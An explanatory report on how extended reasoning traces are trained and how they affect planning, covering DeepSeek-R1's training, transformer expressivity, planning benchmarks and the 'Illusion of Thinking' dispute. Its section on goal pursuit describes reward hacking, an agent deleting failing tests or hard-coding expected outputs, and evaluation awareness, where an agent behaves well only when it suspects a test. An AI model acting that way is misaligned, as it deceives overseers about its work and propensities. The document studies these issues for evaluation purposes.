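# How extended reasoning changes a model's planning and goal pursuit, and how to evaluate models that reason

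## What extended reasoning is and how it adds computation

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers a question or takes an action. This text, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, can run from a few sentences to tens of thousands of words. In it, the model may split a problem into parts, try an approach, drop it and check a result. The practice began as a prompting technique around 2022, when researchers found that language models did better on multi-step problems if the prompt contained worked examples or the phrase "Let's think step by step". Developers later trained models to reason this way, and OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) were the first widely known examples.

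The extra text might let a model look further ahead, change which objective it pursues, or let an observer see its reasons. It might also be mostly padding. Telling these possibilities apart requires some understanding of how a language model produces text.

### From one token to a trace

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, put the size of such a vocabulary in the order of ten thousand entries. From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next one. A sampling procedure picks one of them and appends it to the text, and the lengthened text goes back through the network. If f maps a text to its next token and x is the prompt, then

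f⁰(x) = x,  fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot means writing one thing after the other. Every poem, proof or program that a model of this type produces comes out of that loop.

The computation inside the network is deterministic, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. Chance enters only when the software picks a token, which it usually does by drawing at random from the likelier ones. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different traces and answers. A model's error-incoherence is the share of its error that varies in this way from run to run.

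A reasoning trace does not change the generation loop. The model writes its deliberation first, usually between two markers, and then the answer, whose tokens depend on the trace just as they depend on the prompt. Many systems let the user set a limit or an effort level for the length of the trace. This setting is called the thinking budget, and it can differ from the length actually used. For example, a model with a budget of 30,000 tokens may use only 200 on a simple sum.

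### Training by rewarded answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is the best documented account of how a model comes to write long traces. The paper's first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had learned only to continue text. The researchers showed it no examples of good reasoning. A template asked it to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and it learned the rest by trial and error over 10,400 training steps.

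In each step the developers took 32 questions with checkable answers and had the model write 16 complete responses to each. A program then scored the responses. For a mathematics problem it compared the final answer with a reference answer, and for a programming problem it ran the code against test cases. A further reward, of equal weight, went to responses that used the tags properly. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), turned each score r into an "advantage" by comparing it with the other scores for the same question:

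A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the correct responses more probable and those in the wrong responses less probable, while limiting how far a single update can change the network. If all 16 responses fail, there is no difference to learn from, so this method can only improve a model on questions it already sometimes answers correctly.

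Every token in the response gets the same advantage. A trace that contains a mistaken argument but reaches the right number therefore gets the same reinforcement as a sound derivation. This reinforces the mistaken argument along with the rest of the trace. The scheme does not directly reward a trace for accurately describing how the model reached its answer.

On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and its responses grew longer. Guo and colleagues counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They interpret this as the model developing advanced strategies by itself. But at step 8,200 they also doubled the maximum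 response length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped at that point. Some of the late change may therefore reflect the new limit rather than strategies the model developed.

There are two other reasons to be careful about the growth in length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave 500 mathematics problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting network, and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back over its work. Training only made such passages more frequent. They also found a flaw in the GRPO training objective, which by their analysis divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong response of 1,000 tokens with an advantage of −0.58 carries a penalty of 0.00058 per token, and one of 10,000 tokens with the same advantage carries a tenth of that. Wrong answers therefore tend to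 grow. When Liu and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the standard deviation, wrong responses stopped steadily lengthening and accuracy was maintained.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) derives the same bias and adds an experiment in which a model that learned from right and wrong responses wrote longer outputs than one that learned from right responses only. But in *Beyond Markovian* (2025), responses mostly got shorter during training in three smaller models that already wrote long, reflective traces. A lengthening trace is therefore weak evidence that a model's thinking is improving. Liu and colleagues also found that more self-reflection in R1-Zero did not necessarily go with higher accuracy.

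Researchers also dispute whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only draws out existing ones. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes experiments in which the base model catches up with the trained model when both get many attempts per question. These results suggest that training makes a model more likely to succeed on the first attempt but leaves the range of problems it can solve about the same. In other experiments in the survey, trained models found solutions that the base model never produced. Results from synthetic tasks may reconcile these findings, since reward training extended what a model could do if earlier training had taught it the component skills separately. The question remains open, but it matters less in practice to someone who relies on the model's first answer.

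R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the developers deliberately shaped the traces of the released model, DeepSeek-R1. Human annotators rewrote some of R1-Zero's traces in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in that style, and R1 was trained on the results before its own reward training. R1 writes "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that the vivid style "primarily reflect[s] DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and not a human-like intelligence. They also rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. In the last stage of training, a model that scored responses for harmlessness read the trace as well as the answer.

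DeepSeek published R1's parameters, making it an open-weight model. Outsiders can read its raw traces in full and train probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the network's internal activations. Some closed models show users only a summary of the trace. A summary can omit an important sentence, and a study that relies on summaries partly measures how the summarizer behaves. Raw traces avoid that problem, but as R1's history shows, they may still reflect a style and omissions that the developers trained into them.

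### Why written tokens add computation

The transformer, the usual network design, is a stack of a fixed number of layers. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers, so every pass has the same number of serial steps whether the question is trivial or very hard.

Suppose a ball is hidden under one of five cups, and a model must work out where it is after a list of swaps. The ball's position after each swap depends on its position after the previous one. Parallel shortcuts exist, but even the best known ones need a depth that grows with the list, so a model with a fixed number of layers won't have enough for a long enough list. The model can avoid this problem by writing down the ball's position after every swap. Each written position enters the next pass at the bottom layer, and that pass has only one swap to work out. With L layers and t written tokens, the longest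 possible chain of dependent steps runs through about L × (t + 1) layers instead of L.

*Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), treats depth as the main bottleneck for reasoning that a model does not write down, and describes written steps as a form of external memory. Measurements inside trained networks fit this view. Hu and colleagues report that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the base models they came from, which suggests that the gains come from the longer text rather than from deeper processing of each token.

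Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) formalized the argument in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. They proved theorems about which problems a transformer can solve for inputs of every length n if it can write a certain number of tokens before answering.

| Tokens written first | What a transformer can then solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems within reach of circuits of constant depth (the class TC⁰) | Cannot follow the five cups through a list of any length |
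| About log n | Little more, if anything | No known problem where it helps |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can do | Can follow the cups |
| Polynomial in n (n², n³ and so on) | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time | Finding whether a route connects two points in a network of one-way roads |

The proof works by simulating a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. At each step, the machine reads a symbol on a tape, writes another and moves one place along. Merrill and Sabharwal show how to set up a transformer so that each token it writes records one step. To find the symbol at the machine's current place, the transformer looks back through its output for the last time the machine was there. So t tokens are enough to carry out t steps of any Turing machine. Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that t tokens cannot do more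 than a machine with roughly t + log n cells of memory. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a companion result by Li and colleagues showing that written steps let a constant-depth network solve serial problems that would otherwise need proportionally more layers.

These theorems have limits as evidence about real models. The claims about what a transformer cannot do without a trace rest on conjectures in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, so a deep network may handle twenty swaps well without writing anything. The claims about what a transformer can do with a trace assume an idealized form of attention (the mechanism by which one position in the text draws on others) and a slightly modified design. Most importantly, they establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them or that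 the sentences in an actual trace serve the same function as the tokens in the proof. Three years later, Kolaitis and Sengupta still named the link between such theorems and trained models as a central challenge for the field.

Pan and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of 20 benchmarks that gives some indirect evidence that written reasoning helps by adding serial computation. Step-by-step prompting brought large gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic logic, which is roughly where one would expect serial computation to matter, and had small or even negative effects elsewhere. But the model also does a large amount of computation between one written token and the next that never appears in the text, so even a useful trace may be incomplete.

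### One long trace or many attempts

A user can also use extra tokens to have the model answer the same question many times and combine the results. Sixteen traces of 2,000 tokens use about as many tokens as one trace of 32,000, but no attempt can build on another, so the longest chain of dependent steps is limited to what fits in one short trace. The separate attempts add breadth, because a bad start in one does not affect the others.

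The benefit of repeated attempts depends on how the final answer is chosen. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 16 succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or about 97%. Using that success requires a check that can identify the correct attempt. A common substitute is a majority vote, which helps only if the right answer is also the most frequent one, so it cannot correct an error that the model makes nearly every time. On AIME, voting over repeated attempts raised R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

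The two methods are easy to combine, and published scores do not always make clear which was used. A score for the majority answer, or for the best of many attempts, is not evidence of how well a single trace performs.

### Planning, goals, capability and propensity

An agent is a model that acts in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next command. For example, an agent might be given access to a software project and told to make its failing test suite pass. DeepSeek's reward training included similar tasks, with about 8,000 bug-fixing problems from real projects. Each problem had a description of the bug, the faulty code and a test suite that the code failed.

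Planning means choosing actions by working out where different sequences of actions would lead. A coding agent plans if it works out that changing the date parser would repair three tests but break the export function, and for that reason changes the export function first. Its search depth is how many actions ahead it looks, and its search breadth is how many different first actions it compares. An agent that edits a line, runs the tests and edits another line may reach the same repaired program without planning. A numbered list at the top of an agent's trace doesn't show that it planned either, because the list may have no influence on what the agent does next.

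Goal pursuit means acting to bring about an objective, whether or not it is the one stated in the task. Here the instruction is to make the tests pass, but its author wants working software. An agent could make the tests pass by deleting the ones that fail, or by writing code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's measure without doing what the task was meant to achieve. It can arise in training as well as in use. Guo and colleagues saw it when they rewarded a model using scores from another model trained to judge helpfulness. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. For the same reason, they did not use learned judges like this one for the mathematics and programming tasks.

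Capability is what a model can do when it tries, and propensity is what it tends to do unprompted. Finding the bug is a matter of capability, which evaluators can test fairly by giving the agent good tools, clear instructions and several attempts. To test its propensity to delete tests when nobody has suggested it, they can give it ordinary instructions many times and count how often it does so. An agent may be able to tamper with the tests but never do it. It may also tamper often because it is too weak to find the bug, in which case more capability would improve its conduct. Longer thinking could change capability or propensity, and a single success rate doesn't show which one changed.

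Propensities are the harder of the two to measure, partly because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is evaluating it. If an agent leaves a project's tests alone only when the project looks like an exercise, its score misrepresents its propensity. Reading the trace may help. Faithfulness is the degree to which the factors that produced the answer or action appear in the trace. Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from the trace what the model is doing or will do. An agent whose trace includes its plan to delete a test is monitorable in that respect, even if the trace omits much else.

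### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

Claims that thinking longer makes models better, or worse, rest on comparisons of different types, and these do not answer the same question.

One can compare a reasoning model with an ordinary one. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on AIME and 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 39.2% and 42.0%. Both descend from the same base network, so this comparison is cleaner than most, but R1 also went through different training on different data, and the score differences reflect all of these changes together. R1-Zero and R1 show that factors other than long reasoning matter. Both write long traces and score similarly on AIME, at 77.9% and 79.8%, but on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions about format, R1-Zero scored 46.6% and R1 scored 83.3%. Comparing models therefore shows what would change on switching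 from one to the other, but not how much of the change is due to the thinking.

To measure the effect of extended reasoning, an investigator can run one model on the same tasks with different thinking budgets. The investigator sets the budget independently of the task and the run, so if the bug-fixing agent deletes tests more often with 20,000 tokens than with 2,000, the budget is the cause. Strictly, the experiment measures the effect of the budget setting. A model may not use all the tokens it is allowed, so the investigator should report the lengths actually used. Changing an effort level may also alter the style of the trace along with its length, and a hard cutoff can stop the model in the middle of an argument, which may have happened rarely in training. The result holds for the model and tasks tested.

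The third option is to leave the budget unchanged and sort the model's runs by length. This takes little effort, but the results are easy to misread. Guo and colleagues note that R1 spends few tokens on simple problems and many on complex ones. Suppose the bug-fixing agent writes 2,000 tokens on simple typing errors and repairs 95% of them, and writes 20,000 tokens on obscure timing faults and repairs 40%. Sorting these runs by length would make thinking look harmful, even though the agent might have repaired hardly any of the timing faults with only 2,000 tokens.

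Comparing long and short runs on the same problem removes differences in difficulty between problems, but a run can still be long because the model made an early mistake and had to correct it. The length bias that Liu and colleagues found in GRPO also links longer runs to wrong answers, because it trains a model to be wordy when it is wrong. Length is also an unreliable sign of difficulty. Hu and colleagues cite work in which it often reflected how close a problem was to the training data. Natural run length can still be useful for prediction. If an agent's runs of over 20,000 tokens usually fail, its operator has good reason to inspect them, but this pattern alone doesn't show that cutting them short would help.

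## Planning tests whose answers can be checked

Formal planning problems are useful for testing whether extended reasoning affects planning. The problem statement specifies the objective and all the rules, and a program can check a proposed plan one action at a time, so nobody has to judge whether the plan looks sensible.

### How a formal planning task works

A planning task has an initial state, a set of possible actions and a goal. The state is a list of facts, such as which city a truck is in. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where the goal holds. Researchers usually write tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), with the general rules, called the domain, in one file and the particular objects, initial state and goal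 in another. They can write any number of tasks for one domain.

Suppose that a truck and a package are both in Paris, that a road connects Paris to London, and that the goal is to have the package in London. Three actions are enough:

| Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Truck and package are in the same city | Truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive to London | Truck is in Paris, and a road connects the cities | Truck in London, package in truck |
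| Unload the package | Package is in the truck | Truck in London, package in London |

If the first two actions are swapped, the plan fails, because the truck is already in London when it should be loading the package in Paris. A plan validator is a program that catches such mistakes. It starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then checks whether the final state meets the goal. A plan of 500 actions is invalid if even one of them is impossible.

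Classical planners are programs that find plans by searching through the states that different actions lead to. Finding the shortest plan is harder than finding any valid one. Most of the tests below accept any valid plan, however long, and count the tasks for which a planner or model produces one.

A validator shows that a plan works, but not how the model found it. The model may have looked ahead, followed a familiar procedure for that type of puzzle, or reproduced a solution from its training data. Much of the research on planning in language models has aimed to rule out the last possibility.

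### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

Early claims that language models could plan mostly rested on everyday tasks, where it is hard to tell planning from general knowledge. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) instead used formal domains like those in the International Planning Competition, and the best models of the time performed poorly on them. The best-known domain is Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time.

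To make retrieval less useful, researchers also test models on Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules of Blocksworld but changes the names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026), for example, renames the action "stack" to "act3" and the relation "on" to "pred7". The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, which uses only the logical structure.

By September 2024, the best ordinary language model on plain Blocksworld was Llama 3.1 405B, which solved 62.5% of problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024). OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, then solved 97.8% of the 600 problems in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024). Its score fell to 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld, which changes only the names, but earlier models had solved only a few percent of those problems. The problems were small, with three to five blocks and plans of 2 to 16 steps. When the researchers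 tried longer problems and problems with no solution, they judged the gains to be "not general or robust".

### Frontier models against competition planners

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer models and much harder tasks. The researchers generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some plans ran to more than 1,000 steps. Each model received the two PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and the standard validator VAL checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners with a limit of 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

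They then reran everything with random strings replacing the names of all actions, relations and objects. The table gives the number of tasks solved. For the language models, the second figure is the result with random names. Scorpion Maidu, the strongest of the three planners overall, had won one of the competition's tracks.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
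|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 19 / 3 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 33 / 28 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 5 / 0 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 27 / 14 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 9 / 5 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 10 / 0 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 38 / 34 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 16 / 9 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total | 234 | 157 / 93 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

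Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best planner, and GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA (204), the planner that earlier studies of language models compared them with. I would not give much weight to Gemini's lead of 11 tasks, because it comes from a single attempt at each task. Choosing the best of the three planners for each domain would also have given 253. Still, a result close to the planners' is a large change, because models of this type were failing on problems with five blocks a few years earlier.

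The models' results varied widely between domains. They did best where the same pattern of actions repeats, as in Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts at a gate). They were weak in Rovers, which involves coordinating several planetary vehicles, and in Sokoban, where an agent can push boxes but not pull them. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the Rovers tasks, while LAMA solved 34.

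With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, GPT-5 26% fewer and DeepSeek-R1 41% fewer. Gemini's small loss doesn't seem to be explained by its recognizing the domains, provided that its traces mention recognition whenever it occurs. In the traces, it consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, for example by recognizing a grid with pushable boxes as Sokoban, and training on similar tasks may have helped it there. But it never identified the other four domains, and its losses there were no worse. Based on the table, it went from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it recognized and from 141 to 134 in the others.

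Names still matter a good deal for many models. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports that two open-weight reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, performed much worse after renaming. In one domain of the study, the success rate of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 60% to 98% after the researchers asked it to translate the disguised names back into meaningful ones. Most of the difficulty there seems to have been working out what the symbols stood for.

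Gemini's traces also show how it could produce such long plans. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the target stacks from the bottom up. This method always works and takes at most four actions per block, so a 400-step plan for 100 blocks requires keeping careful track of the blocks but hardly any search. It also wastes moves, since some blocks may already be in the right place. But *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 frequently produced the shortest possible Blocksworld plans on problems where LAMA's plans became wasteful, then began to fail intermittently as the problems grew. LAMA doesn't guarantee shortest plans, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners designed to find them still have a decisive advantage.

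The models also need far more computing resources than the planners, which use one processor core and typically finish in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory to run. On the disguised tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially longer traces, some of which reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, but it still solved slightly fewer tasks.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

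In June 2025, a few months before GPT-5 appeared, a group at Apple reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). They tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks it takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. The others were Blocks World, a checker-jumping puzzle, and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents share a small boat and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also present. The researchers took 25 samples per puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

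Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did as well or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the versions with thinking did clearly better. Beyond some size, which depended on the model and the puzzle, the accuracy of both versions fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models also began to write shorter traces, although most were well below their token limit. The researchers took this shortening as a sign of a fundamental limit on how thinking scales with difficulty.

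They also put the solution procedure into the prompt, so that the model only had to carry it out, but its accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. For the Tower of Hanoi, this is good evidence that the model's difficulty is with execution. It is weaker evidence for the checkers puzzle, because the procedure was a backtracking search, so the model still had to try different moves to find the ones that worked.

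Two objections to the original study were plainly right. Both appear in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply for which Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. First, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, so the models had received zero for failing to solve impossible puzzles. Second, Lawsen calculated that a Tower of Hanoi solution takes about ten tokens per move, so the full answer for more than 12 disks doesn't fit within a limit of 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues dropped both sets of puzzles in a revised version of the study.

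The central finding still holds after these corrections, since most of the models failed well before either problem arises. Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around the fortieth or fiftieth. In River Crossing, the models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit. He suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have, and cites outputs in which a model cut the list short to keep its answer brief. If so, the scores partly reflect a tendency to abbreviate rather than a lack of capability. However, abbreviating would make a list incomplete, which doesn't explain a wrong move near the beginning.

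Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the answers were right, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The program is a textbook exercise, so this shows that the models know the method, but not that they can apply it by hand for hundreds of moves. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, let models run code. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes declared solvable River Crossing puzzles logically impossible. With a Python interpreter, it solved one with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after a simulation exposed a flaw in its first method. GPT-4o, an ordinary model with the same tools, ran a faulty method and did not catch the error. Shojaee and colleagues replied that tools would hide the ability they wanted to measure. Khan's test is more relevant to someone deciding whether to deploy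 a system that has tools, but it consists of a few recorded sessions and gives no success rate.

Part of the disagreement is about what makes a puzzle difficult. Lawsen notes that the Tower of Hanoi has very long solutions with moves that are each easy to determine, while Blocks World has short solutions, but finding the shortest is computationally hard. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) includes both kinds of puzzle in its benchmark, with long plans that repeat a simple pattern and short Blocks World plans whose subgoals interfere with each other. A long solution mainly tests whether a model can avoid mistakes over many moves.

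### How small error rates limit long plans

Some simple probability shows how demanding that is. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the run. The probability of getting H steps right in a row is p multiplied by itself H times, or pᴴ. To find the length at which the model succeeds with probability s, set the two equal and take logarithms:

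pᴴ = s,  so  H ln p = ln s,  and  H = ln s / ln p.

A run has even odds of success (s = 0.5) at about 69 steps if accuracy per step is 99%, and at about 693 steps if it is 99.9%. When p is close to 1, the run length with even odds is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes that length ten times as long. A test of single steps would barely show this improvement, because the score would rise by only 0.9 percentage points.

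A model can get the same benefit by correcting its errors. Suppose it still makes a mistake in one step out of a hundred, but rereads its work and corrects nine mistakes in ten before they affect anything else. If the checking never spoils a correct step, the rate of uncorrected errors is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the horizon is again about 693 steps. The model looks no further ahead than it did before, so long valid plans are not evidence of deep search. Researchers have to measure search depth separately, for example from the moves a model considers in a board game.

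The formula also shows that a sudden collapse like the one in the Apple results doesn't require any special limit on reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk towers. If its error rate was constant, its accuracy was about 99.3% per move, which predicts a success rate of 43% for seven disks, 3% for nine and 0.1% for ten. The rate falls this quickly because each additional disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the probability of success. With about 25 samples per size, a model with a true success rate of 3% will often solve none, which is what Shojaee and colleagues found for nine disks. Khan and colleagues make the same point with 13 disks, where a model with 99.99% accuracy per move would finish without error only 44% of the time.

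Shojaee and colleagues answered a related objection by setting the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always picks its most probable token. R1 still collapsed, slightly earlier than before. This rules out random sampling as the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes without it, and those mistakes compound in the same way.

Compounding errors don't explain all of the study's results. At 99.3% accuracy per move, a model would complete an 11-move River Crossing about 93% of the time, but the models mostly failed. They seem to have had trouble finding the right moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models saw few examples in training because larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web. In Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also sometimes made its first error earlier with 12 disks than with 10, so its accuracy per move probably wasn't constant.

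### Carrying out a plan that is already given

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), which derives the horizon formula, also tests execution without planning. The model received a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, it was given one word, looked up the word's number and added it to a running total. The sequence of words was the plan, so the model only had to carry it out.

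Without thinking, all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made an error. By the formula, its accuracy averaged no more than about 95.5% per step, and a model that stayed at 99% would have kept better than even odds of an unbroken run until turn 69. The models' accuracy therefore fell as the run went on, so the assumption of constant accuracy is wrong for them. They made hardly any errors when the researchers tested looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers separately, but had trouble keeping track of the total while doing both.

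The length of the input is one possible reason for the decline. To separate it from other causes, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of previous turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Models made more new errors when the record contained more errors. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it plausibly happens because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began. Larger models performed better with long records that contained no errors, but their own mistakes still made further mistakes more likely.

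Qwen3 models with thinking enabled did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reward training may have made the models less inclined to continue an existing pattern, or the models may benefit from starting fresh each turn, because the software removes earlier traces from the record and the new traces do not refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models also lasted longer when the researchers showed them only the most recent turns, which supports the second explanation.

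The researchers then measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not handle more than six words. With it, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro one in 540. Taking a majority vote over many short answers from Gemma3 12B, with the same number of tokens as written reasoning would use, helped only slightly, as expected if written steps help by adding serial computation.

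Deliberate checking helped less than the nine-in-ten example might suggest. When the researchers told the models to verify their previous total before each turn, the Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and some made arithmetic mistakes while verifying. The Gemma models did better at first but ran out of context sooner. At least in this task, making fewer errors per step may therefore matter more than repairing them.

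Adding numbers from a list is much simpler than most planning, and Sinha and colleagues regard success at it as necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. A network could also, in principle, learn to add the whole list in parallel, so they repeated the last test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are believed to require serial steps. Models without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices, and written reasoning again helped substantially.

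### Thinking or newer training

Extended reasoning is probably only one cause of the rise from early failures to competition level. In the tests by Corrêa and colleagues, GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. They attribute the last jump to GPT-5's training for reasoning, which probably explains a large part of it, but the three models also differ in size, training data and much else. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both write reasoning traces, and they solved 161 and 245 tasks respectively, so a gain of 84 tasks came without any change from an ordinary model to a reasoning model.

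Goebel and Zips (2025), in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, compare models with less of this confusion. They tested nine models on 93 planning problems in five domains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 63.4% with its thinking mode and 58.1% without, a difference of five problems. Thinking raised its average planning time from 29 to 113 seconds. Gemini 2 Flash Thinking solved 35.5% and Gemini 2 Flash 23.7%, but the thinking version was a separate experimental variant, so its training may account for some of that difference.

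Even the Claude comparison probably understates the value of written reasoning. The prompt required every model to outline its approach and give a reason for each action, so the version without thinking mode also wrote out some deliberation. The small gain from thinking mode therefore reflects only the effect of additional thinking on one set of problems, and Shojaee and colleagues found that such gains depend heavily on how hard the problems are.

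## What the written deliberation contains and whether moves follow from it

Researchers can't tell from a valid plan alone how the model found it. The reasoning trace may also contain subproblems, checks, abandoned attempts and imagined future moves, which researchers can label and count. Establishing what these passages do is harder. A passage that reads like a correction may not correct anything, and a model can write out several moves of a game and then choose its next move for other reasons.

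### Labelling the steps of a trace

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, introduced a widely used set of four labels. They applied it to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can reach 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. In that puzzle, the four behaviours might look like this:

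| Behaviour | Meaning | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | Naming an intermediate target | "First make 8, then multiply by 4" |
| Verification | Checking a result | "30 + 3 is 33, which is one too high" |
| Backtracking | Dropping an approach for another | "Adding isn't working, so try multiplying" |
| Backward chaining | Working back from the goal | "32 is 8 × 4, so the other numbers must make 8" |

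GPT-4o-mini did the labelling. Later studies kept and tightened the scheme. The labelling instructions in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), for instance, allow only one label per step and separate verification (the check itself) from backtracking (changing course after a failed check). *Your thoughts tell who you are* (2025) uses the four behaviours as a baseline for telling models apart by their traces, and *ReasoningFlow* (2026) matches similar behaviours to its own labels for each step's role in the text.

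Gandhi's group studied why reward training helps some models much more than others. They gave two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, the same 250 steps of training on Countdown. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four behaviours more often before training.

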